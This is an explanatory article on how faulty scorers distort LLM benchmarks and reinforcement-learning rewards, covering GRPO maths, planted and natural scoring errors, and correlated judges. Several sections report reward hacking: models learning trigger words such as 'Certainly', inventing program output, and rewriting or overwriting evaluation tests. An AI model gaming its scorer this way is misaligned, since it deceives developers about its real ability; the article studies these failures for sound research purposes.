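Safety evaluations often detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot help", which makes them sensitive to changes in wording. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared this method with the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 by testing Gemma checkpoints on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. For the base model, phrase matching found refusals in 0.4 per cent of responses and LlamaGuard-3 in 3.2 per cent. For fine-tuned models, phrase matching usually gave the higher figure.

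When that reversal occurs, phrase matching shows a larger rise in refusals from fine-tuning than LlamaGuard-3 does. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* suggests that base models don't reliably use the standard phrases, so phrase matching misses some of their refusals. However, LlamaGuard-3 is designed to detect harmful content, not refusals, so the comparison doesn't establish which rise is more accurate.

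*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) checked phrase matching against a DeepSeek model instructed to label each response as a refusal or compliance. Across 3,000 responses from several models and training stages, phrase matching counted 63.1 per cent as refusals and the DeepSeek model counted 58.6 per cent. In most disagreements, the response gave a warning and then complied, but phrase matching counted it as a refusal. The researchers reviewed about a fifth of the disagreements and agreed with the DeepSeek model every time. Fine-tuning that taught a model to add warnings could therefore raise its measured refusal rate even if it complied just as often, but the published figures combine all the training stages, so they can't show whether this happened.

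## What happens when the faulty scorer also supplies the training reward?

In reinforcement learning, the scores determine which responses the model learns to repeat, so a scoring error changes the model as well as its score. The damage depends more on the kind of error than on how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow training, but if the scorer consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer, the model can stop improving or lose its ability to do the task.

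### How verdicts become updates

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1, or a variant of it. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same problem, and the scorer gives each response a reward r<sub>i</sub>, here 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)) / (std(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>) + ε)

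Here std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem, and three are correct. The table shows the advantages under a perfect scorer, and under scorers that reject one correct answer, accept one wrong answer, or do both:

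| Answers | Perfect scorer | One false negative | One false positive | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers, always accepted | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| Correct answer affected by the false negative | +1.29 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Wrong answer affected by the false positive | −0.77 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| Four wrong answers, always rejected | −0.77 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

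With both errors, the average reward is still 3/8, so a developer watching the reward would not notice them. But training discourages one of the correct answers and reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as it does the other two correct ones.

A single error matters most on problems that the policy rarely solves. If only one of the eight answers is correct and the scorer rejects it, all the rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. If no answer is correct and the scorer accepts one, that wrong answer has an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

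### Why random errors slow learning

A scoring error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A correct response then earns an average reward of t, and a wrong one earns f. The difference, J, measures how strongly the reward favours correct responses.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. On average, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/√(m(1 − m)), where m is the share of responses that the scorer accepts. If a is the policy's chance of solving a particular problem, and η is the learning rate, their simplest model predicts that a changes at this rate:

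da/dt = η × J/√(m(1 − m)) × a²(1 − a)²

Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- **J above zero:** accuracy on the problem rises towards 100 per cent. Errors affect the speed but not the destination. With J at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.
- **J at zero:** the reward favours neither correct nor wrong answers, so accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall.
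- **J below zero:** the reward favours wrong answers, and accuracy falls towards zero.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed the verdicts of the unit tests. They used groups of eight responses and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training, and after 1,410 steps the results were:

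| Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | J | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.16 |

The directions match the prediction, including the collapse when J was only slightly negative. The runs stopped while the noisier ones were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

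At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula for the advantage gap may explain this. At the starting accuracy of 12.8 per cent, the gap is about 1.6 if the scorer rejects 70 per cent of correct answers, but 0.7 if it accepts 70 per cent of wrong ones. In groups of only eight, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. At high accuracy, the formula predicts that false negatives slow training more.

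The prediction that errors affect only speed also depends on the training method. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. With this penalty, accuracy in Rad and colleagues' equations settles below 100 per cent, at a level that depends on J, and longer training would not raise it further. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with this penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

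### How much random noise can training tolerate?

In some experiments, training tolerated a surprising amount of noise. For *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The reward was mainly the share of unit tests a program passed. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of responses with probability p, making a new random choice each time the problem came up.

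Reversing the results for a whole group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, which has the correct sign when p is below 50 per cent. Without noise, the average validation reward late in training was 0.890 out of 1. It stayed within 0.01 of that at noise rates up to 20 per cent, but was about 0.02 lower at 30 per cent and substantially lower at 40 per cent.

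These results are less reassuring than the paper's title. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and there were only 90 validation problems. The researchers also added no noise to the part of the reward that penalised responses without a proper code block, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format. When they reversed results for individual responses or individual tests instead of whole groups, 10 per cent noise lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864 and 0.854 respectively. Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a general tolerance threshold or show that training can withstand persistent errors.

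Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) found similar tolerance in mathematics. When they reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, training still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent without noise. At 50 per cent, where J is zero, the model did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent noise, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that a particular model will improve.

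### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A scoring error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the response or the problem, such as a word, a format or a type of answer. The policy can learn to produce a feature that the scorer rewards, but it can't learn to cause a random error. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

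Suppose a scorer accepts every response that contains the word "Certainly", and 5 per cent of the policy's wrong answers contain it. If the scorer makes no other errors, f is 5 per cent and J is 0.95, which looks excellent. But the word earns the reward even when the answer is wrong, so training can make it more common until nearly every response contains it. By then f is close to 100 per cent and J is close to zero. All the responses in a group earn the same reward, so the policy stops learning.

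Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors like this in an otherwise perfect scorer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The training ran for 500 steps and used a variant of GRPO. Because a program can calculate the right answer exactly, they could track true accuracy alongside the faulty reward. They then tested each model on 500 new problems:

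| Error in the training reward | Qwen accuracy (%) | OLMo accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in responses containing `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
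| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the two models' accuracy was 20.6 and 16.2 per cent. Random scoring errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the scorer rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting responses that contained `\[`, a common LaTeX marker, did almost no lasting harm, because the models learned to leave it out.

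The systematic false positives were much worse. With the 10 per cent tolerance, accuracy plateaued well below the level reached with normal training. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50, after which almost every response earned the reward. Evaluating the models with the same scorer would have given nearly perfect arithmetic scores, while true accuracy was 69.2 per cent for Qwen and 54.3 per cent for OLMo.

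An extreme false-negative rate did less damage than these false positives. In another experiment, the scorer rejected every response that a language detector classified as English, which initially meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the detector misclassify its responses. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. A scorer that rejected every answer to one type of problem would be more harmful, because the policy could not earn any reward on those problems.

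### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

When the trigger was "Certainly", the models began responses with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote what looked like a Python program and then made up its output. For the problem above, the response ended with −33.054 instead of 79.637. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a way of answering that didn't work.

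Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They used the perfect scorer to calculate the advantage of every response, then averaged the advantages of the responses that contained the trigger. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one phrase per run. Four of the runs show how the conditional advantage and the phrase's initial frequency work together:

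| Trigger phrase | Responses containing it before training (%) | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |

The first two phrases appeared in good solutions, so training reinforced them along with correct reasoning until the reward no longer distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. "Let me verify" was associated with worse answers and was rare enough that it gradually disappeared. "Reason step by" was almost as harmful but more common, and the model eventually repeated the prompt instead of solving the problem.

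A low error rate at the start of training can be misleading. When Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance range, so that the scorer accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer errors initially but the outcome was worse. They suggest that the one-sided tolerance pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

The effect of a faulty scorer also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did no harm. But the model collapsed under most of the numerical tolerances, probably because it could already produce answers that were nearly right. Even a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000, which the AReaL reward code uses, caused a plateau. That result applies to decimal sums, where near misses are common. The tolerance would matter less for problems with small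 whole-number answers.

The broad pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all the experiments used one arithmetic task and errors the researchers planted, and a real scorer is likely to have several faults at once.

### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about noisy rewards than Plesner and colleagues did. They replaced correct reference answers with the kind of wrong answers that language models give. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were meant to be wrong. The second loss might have been greater if 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong references had not turned out to be correct. Gupta and Joshi say the wrong answers came from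 the model's own errors, while Egashira and colleagues say they came from another language model.

The type of error largely explains the disagreement. A scorer that reverses its verdicts at random rewards many unrelated mistakes, and their effects tend to cancel out over many problems. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake each time the problem appears, and if that mistake comes from a common flaw in reasoning, other wrong references may reward the flaw too. The policy can trigger a scoring error on every problem with "Certainly", but it can't do so with wrong references, so it loses accuracy gradually instead of collapsing.

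### Correct answers that the scorer rejects

The planted false negatives did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them, but natural ones can be harder to avoid. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based mathematics scorer had rejected and found that 38.5 per cent were correct. The scorer had usually rejected these correct responses because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

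The 38.5 per cent is a share of rejected responses, so it isn't the false-negative rate. For example, if the scorer had correctly accepted as many responses as it rejected, the false-negative rate would be about 28 per cent.

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, to correct the reward by checking only the responses that the rules reject. Training with TinyV raised the average score from 51.82 with the rules alone to 54.46, and lengthened each training step by 6 per cent. The uncorrected false negatives slowed early learning and lowered the final result. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers TinyV accepted, so its effect on false positives is unknown.

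### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

Rajan audited coding benchmarks, found many tasks whose tests would accept a wrong patch, and called for an experiment to measure how such tests affect training. Zhang (2026) ran that experiment on MBPP in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses.

Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks, with the same settings and amount of computation, changing only the reward. To earn it, one version had to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other a separate set of about 105 per task. Each version ran with five random seeds for 400 steps. Zhang then scored both on new problems, using the larger kind of test set.

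The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems than the model trained with the larger tests. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. A developer who judged progress by the training reward would therefore have overestimated the model's ability, even though the faulty reward did little measurable harm to what the model learned.

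Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward under the original tests but failed the larger set. Weighted by frequency, 47.57 per cent of these programs contained real bugs (95 per cent interval, 36.4 to 60.5 per cent).

Unlike the planted errors, these persistent errors didn't cause a plateau or collapse. The rewarded false positives were already common in the first training steps and did not become more common, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. The untrained model wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes rather than taught the model to look for weak tests. A likely reason is that each gap in the tests lets a different wrong program pass. A bug that passes the tests for one task usually won't help with the next, whereas the word "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem.

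A low-compute check before training also predicted where the errors would occur. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives rewarded in training, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the difference on new problems again stayed within the margin. But all three models were small, and the tasks were short. A larger model, or one trained much longer, might learn to find gaps in the tests. Zhang makes no claim about such models.

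### When models find real weaknesses

Some real scorers have weaknesses that a model can exploit on almost any problem. Some judges, for example, accept responses with no content, and training against them has collapsed, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment with a fine-tuned judge.

A judge without such an obvious weakness can also be harmful. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 that real tests produced. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of correct results, but a lower share of those the smaller judge accepted were correct. Each judge was used in only one run, so the experiment can't show which of their differences mattered.

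A policy with access to the evaluation program may be able to rewrite it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Phi-4-mini learned to do this in 99.9 per cent of its responses and ended with a true success rate of 1.2 per cent on programming problems. In another study they cite, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests without first seeing examples. Whether a weakness causes harm therefore depends partly on whether the policy ever tries the behaviour that exploits it.

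### Correcting the update for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can adjust the update instead of replacing the scorer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two ways to do this. One, the backward correction, replaces each reward r with (r − f)/J, where f is the fraction of wrong answers the scorer accepts and J is the fraction of correct answers it accepts minus f. Suppose the scorer accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, so J is 0.8. An accepted response then gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. Correct answers average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, the same as under a perfect scorer.

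The backward correction needs both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J is small. If the scorer accepts 55 per cent of correct answers and 45 per cent of wrong ones, J is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, and the corrected reward is 5.5 for an accepted answer and −4.5 for a rejected one. These rewards are still right on average, but individual updates vary widely.

The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate, n. It gives accepted responses a weight of n and rejected ones a weight of n − 1, so the weights are 0.1 and −0.9 when n is 10 per cent. Correct answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones an average weight of −J, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers. To estimate n during training, the researchers send a random sample of rejected responses to a small judge such as TinyV and count how many it accepts.

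Neither correction works if it is applied before GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages the same, apart from the tiny effect of ε. The researchers therefore use the corrected values in the update in place of the usual advantages.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real scorers, they found that the corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The forward correction also failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, even when it used the true error rates.

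Nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive, but both would probably fail. Both still give a higher reward to an accepted response than to a rejected one, so a wrong answer containing "Certainly" would still score higher than a wrong answer without it. Once every response contained the word, J would be zero and the backward correction would divide by zero.

Occasionally using a more accurate scorer is more promising. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the perfect scorer once every 10 steps mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, but with correct arithmetic.

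## How do averages hide scoring errors?

A benchmark score is an average of verdicts, and very different sets of verdicts can have the same average. A score can therefore look right, or appear to improve, even when many of the verdicts are wrong.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the scorer rejects 10 per cent of the correct answers and accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The 50 errors in each direction cancel out, so the reported score is still 50 per cent even though 100 verdicts are wrong. Comparing only this total with a human marker's total would not reveal the errors.

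Errors cancel in the average score when the scorer rejects as many correct answers as it accepts wrong ones. If n is the false-negative rate and f is the false-positive rate, this happens at a true accuracy of f/(f + n), which is 50 per cent when the two rates are equal. The score is too high for models below that accuracy and too low for models above it. If both rates are 10 per cent, a model with a true accuracy of 20 per cent scores 26 per cent, and one with a true accuracy of 80 per cent scores 74 per cent.

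### Different errors on different questions

An average can also combine questions that the scorer handles well with questions that it handles badly. Suppose half the answers on a benchmark are whole numbers and half are algebraic expressions. The scorer never accepts a wrong answer and always accepts a correct whole number, but it rejects many correct expressions until training makes the model's notation plainer:

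| | True accuracy, before → after (%) | Correct answers accepted, before → after (%) | Score, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 80 → 75 | 100 → 100 | 80 → 75 |
| Expressions | 60 → 60 | 60 → 95 | 36 → 57 |
| All questions | 70 → 67.5 | 83 → 98 | 58 → 66 |

The model's score has risen by 8 points, even though the model has become worse at the whole-number half of the benchmark and no better at the expressions half. Reporting the two halves separately would reveal the loss on whole numbers, but it would also show a 21-point rise on expressions, which a developer could easily mistake for a new skill in algebra.

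The size and direction of the change depend on the mix of questions. If 80 per cent of the answers were whole numbers, the score would rise only slightly, from 71.2 to 71.4 per cent. At 90 per cent, it would fall from 75.6 to 73.2 per cent.

A scorer's average accuracy can hide large differences between types of answer. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared several scorers with human labels on 5,556 answers from a small Qwen model. A string comparison that first tidied the notation agreed with the labels on 89.5 per cent of all answers, but the figure was 96.8 per cent for answers containing square roots and 60.3 per cent for answers with a unit written as text. Error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 49.0 per cent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent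 of those to the easiest quarter, so it would miss much of a model's progress on hard problems.

Models also have real strengths and weaknesses that an overall score hides. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with every question labelled by subject, and uses it to test 15 open models. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy on the English questions differed by no more than 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median of the average gap within subjects was 4.70. For 29.5 per cent of all pairs, the model that did better on science did worse on art and sport. If a scorer's errors also vary by subject, the overall score combines these real differences with false ones.

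### Answers that the parser cannot read

An evaluation program has to do something with a response that the parser cannot read. It can count the response as wrong or leave it out of the calculation, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems both before and after training, but learns to write answers that the parser can read:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
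| Correct responses | 60 | 60 |
| Unreadable responses | 30 | 5 |
| Unreadable responses that are correct | 12 | 2 |
| Score with unreadable responses counted as wrong | 48/100 = 48.0% | 58/100 = 58.0% |
| Score with unreadable responses left out | 48/70 = 68.6% | 58/95 = 61.1% |

The first method shows a gain of 10 points and the second a loss of 7.5, although the model's accuracy has not changed. Leaving out unreadable responses gives the true accuracy only if they are correct as often as the readable ones. Here, only 40 per cent of the unreadable responses are correct. Unreadable responses could easily be correct less often in practice, because a model is more likely to run out of space on a hard problem.

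A scorer can look better than it is when its agreement with human labels is averaged over only the answers it scored. In Xin's comparison, a numerical scorer agreed with the human labels on 98.2 per cent of the answers it scored, compared with 89.5 per cent for a string comparison. But the numerical scorer scored only 30.9 per cent of the answers, while the string comparison scored all of them.

### Why more samples don't remove the error

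Researchers often repeat an evaluation with more questions, more answers per question or more random seeds. This reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a scoring error that affects every repetition.

The expected squared error of an average of N independent verdicts is b² + v/N, where b is the scorer's bias (the expected score minus the true accuracy) and v is the variance of one verdict. A larger N reduces only v/N. Suppose the true accuracy is 60 per cent and the scorer's errors lower the expected score to 55 per cent. With 100 questions, a typical 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 65 per cent, which includes the true accuracy. With 10,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 54 to 56 per cent and excludes the true accuracy.

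Repeated answers to the same question add even less information if the scorer tends to make the same error on all of them. If k verdicts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, statisticians estimate the number of independent verdicts they are worth as:

k<sub>eff</sub> = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. With no correlation, eight verdicts are worth eight. With perfect correlation, they are worth one.

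Xin applied this formula to groups of eight answers, the kind GRPO compares during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered each of 24,998 mathematics problems eight times, and rule-based scorers marked the answers. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53 (95 per cent interval, 0.50 to 0.56), so eight verdicts were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. More answers would hardly help, because k<sub>eff</sub> cannot exceed 1/0.53, or about 1.9, at this correlation.

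One explanation is that a model usually writes its answers to a problem in the same form, so a scorer that can't parse one will reject most of the others too. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but close to zero for answers with units.

Shared difficulty could also produce the correlation, and Xin doesn't try to separate the two explanations. Suppose a scorer misjudges 5 per cent of answers to half the problems and 55 per cent of answers to the other half. Even if its errors on each problem are independent, pooling all the problems gives a correlation of about 0.30.

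Xin calculated the correlation from the scorers' verdicts and the reference answers, without using the human labels, so it is unclear how well the figure separates scoring errors from the model's own mistakes, which also cluster on hard problems. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar problem with repeated verdicts from a model judge. A good judge consistently accepts correct responses and rejects wrong ones, so pooling correct and wrong responses makes its verdicts look highly correlated. The paper therefore calculates the design effect separately for each group. Xin's 1.7 is a useful warning against treating eight answers as eight independent tests, but it is a weak estimate of how often scoring errors occur together.

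### Nine judges with about two independent votes

Using several model judges seems like a way around this problem, since different models might make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common choice as correct.

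The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine judges agreed on a pair, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time.

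Kohli tested whether shared difficulty explained the 22-point shortfall by grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of it, or 13.5 per cent with finer groups. The sample deliberately included many pairs that divided people, so some of the judges' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

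Adding judges brought little improvement. Five judges were worth only 1.96 independent votes, and standard methods of weighting the votes made up at most 11 per cent of the shortfall. Choosing judges from different companies did not guarantee independence either, since the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A panel of judges can still be worth using. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. However, most judges in a panel may favour the same style. If training teaches the model that style, a comparison before and after training will show a false gain, and a larger panel will show much the same gain with a narrower error bar.

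### Flat scores and changing problems

Real gains and losses can cancel in an average, just as scoring errors can. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on mathematics questions without reference answers. The reward treated each model's most common answer as correct, so when that answer was wrong, it had the same effect as a wrong reference answer. Pass@1, the average accuracy of a single answer, stayed flat or rose for every model on each of two benchmarks. But accuracy fell substantially on 21.6 per cent of the problems, and the models newly learned only 0.7 per cent.

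The definitions exaggerate the contrast. A problem counted as degraded if its accuracy started at 50 per cent or more and fell by over 20 points, so the model might still solve it most of the time. A problem counted as learned only if its accuracy rose from below 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent. Starting accuracy was averaged over the first three checkpoints, so any very rapid improvement would have counted as existing ability.

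The 21.6 per cent figure is an average that hides large differences. On MATH-500, 53.8 per cent of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B. The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues report an average fall of 63 points on the degraded problems, which would leave overall accuracy at no more than about 45 per cent, but they give a final pass@1 of 52.1 per cent. The two results may come from different checkpoints or measurements.

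Similar changes occur when the reward uses reference answers. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 per cent, so the net change was small. *RLoop* (2025) found that models often forgot more than 10 per cent of problems between checkpoints, and sometimes as many as 35 per cent. Averages could also hide improvement, since *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes models that improved on hard problems while forgetting easy ones.

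Counting lost and gained problems shows changes that an average hides, but the counts still depend on the scorer. A problem appears lost if the model still solves it but now writes the answer in a form the scorer rejects.

### When rankings survive but gains do not

A scorer can rank models correctly and still misstate the gaps between them. If its error rates are the same for every model and J is positive, a model with higher true accuracy always has a higher expected score, but the gaps in expected score are smaller than the gaps in true accuracy whenever J is below 1.

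Rankings can also stay correct despite unequal error rates if the models' true accuracies are far apart. If scoring errors move each model's score by up to 5 points in either direction, two models that truly differ by 20 points will stay in order, but two checkpoints that differ by 2 points may not.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* simulated wrong subject labels for 30 per cent of the questions, and the rankings of the 15 models within each subject still had an average correlation of about 0.96 with the original rankings. The simulated errors were in the subject labels, not in the scoring of answers, so the test doesn't show that rankings would stay stable if the scorer changed.

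A rank correlation of 0.99 after re-scoring would be weak evidence that a particular gain was real. If two neighbours in a ranking of 15 models swap places, the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.996. If those neighbours are the checkpoints before and after training, the swap turns a gain into a loss. The size of a gain can also change a lot while the order stays the same. In Zhou's experiment, the trained Qwen3-8B beat the original by 66.4 points with the answer-line scorer but by 7.6 points with the answer-or-box scorer.

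Some model rankings change completely when the scoring method changes. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) marked the answers of 12 models to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, once with strict string matching and once with a model judge. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, not significantly different from zero. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict matching, but the judge accepted 93.9 per cent of the rejected answers it reviewed. The model tied for first place when an answer counted as correct if either method accepted it.

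The models' scores from the judge were close together, between 87.2 and 94.8 per cent, so small differences could change their order. All 12 models had the same result on 148 of the questions, so those questions couldn't help distinguish them. Pall expected longer answers might explain the judge's corrections, but length had no clear effect after adjusting for the model and the type of question. The models also had different output limits, which may have affected some more than others.

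Some gains remain with a second scorer. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which uses detailed marking criteria to improve answers to health questions, repeated its evaluation with OpenAI's o3 in place of GPT-4.1 as the judge. The improvements were very similar with both judges, so they probably didn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4.1. But both judges came from OpenAI and used the same criteria, and any preference they shared would have affected both results.

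## How can a measured gain be checked and corrected?

A developer who has saved the responses from both checkpoints can do most of the work of checking a gain without generating new responses. The steps below start with those that take the least effort, and the developer can stop early if some of them show that the gain is too uncertain to report.

### Score the reference answers against themselves

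Evaluators can check a scorer by giving it each reference answer, written in the format the prompt requests, as if a model had produced it. Every answer should pass. If the scorer rejects 10 of 500, a model that answers those problems exactly as the reference does will lose 2 percentage points. For code, evaluators can run the reference solution through the tests.

The same script can then pair each problem with the next problem's reference answer. Nearly all of these pairs should fail, except where the two problems share an answer. This takes seconds for most answer-matching scorers and catches gross errors in both directions, whether the scorer accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. It doesn't test how the scorer handles answers written differently from the reference.

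### Count the unreadable responses at each checkpoint

Let m be the measured score and u the share of responses that the parser can't read, and suppose the evaluation program counts those responses as wrong. If the parser had read them all, the score would have been between m and m + u. Using subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training, the gain would have been between (m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>) − u<sub>0</sub> and (m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>) + u<sub>1</sub>.

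If the score rises from 48 to 58 per cent while the share of unreadable responses falls from 30 to 5 per cent, the true gain could be anywhere from −20 to +15 points, depending on how many of the unreadable responses were correct. If the unreadable share were 1 per cent at both checkpoints, the range would be 9 to 11 points. Neither range accounts for responses that the parser misread.

*CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models behave when their inputs and outputs are compressed, has a rule against reporting an accuracy gain from compression if the parser could read less than 95 per cent of the uncompressed responses. Of its 80 combinations of model, test and condition, 45 fell below that limit. In one, the parser read only 49.2 per cent of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary responses, and light compression raised that figure by 38.7 points. A 95 per cent limit still allows a false gain of up to 5 points,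 which is larger than many published improvements.

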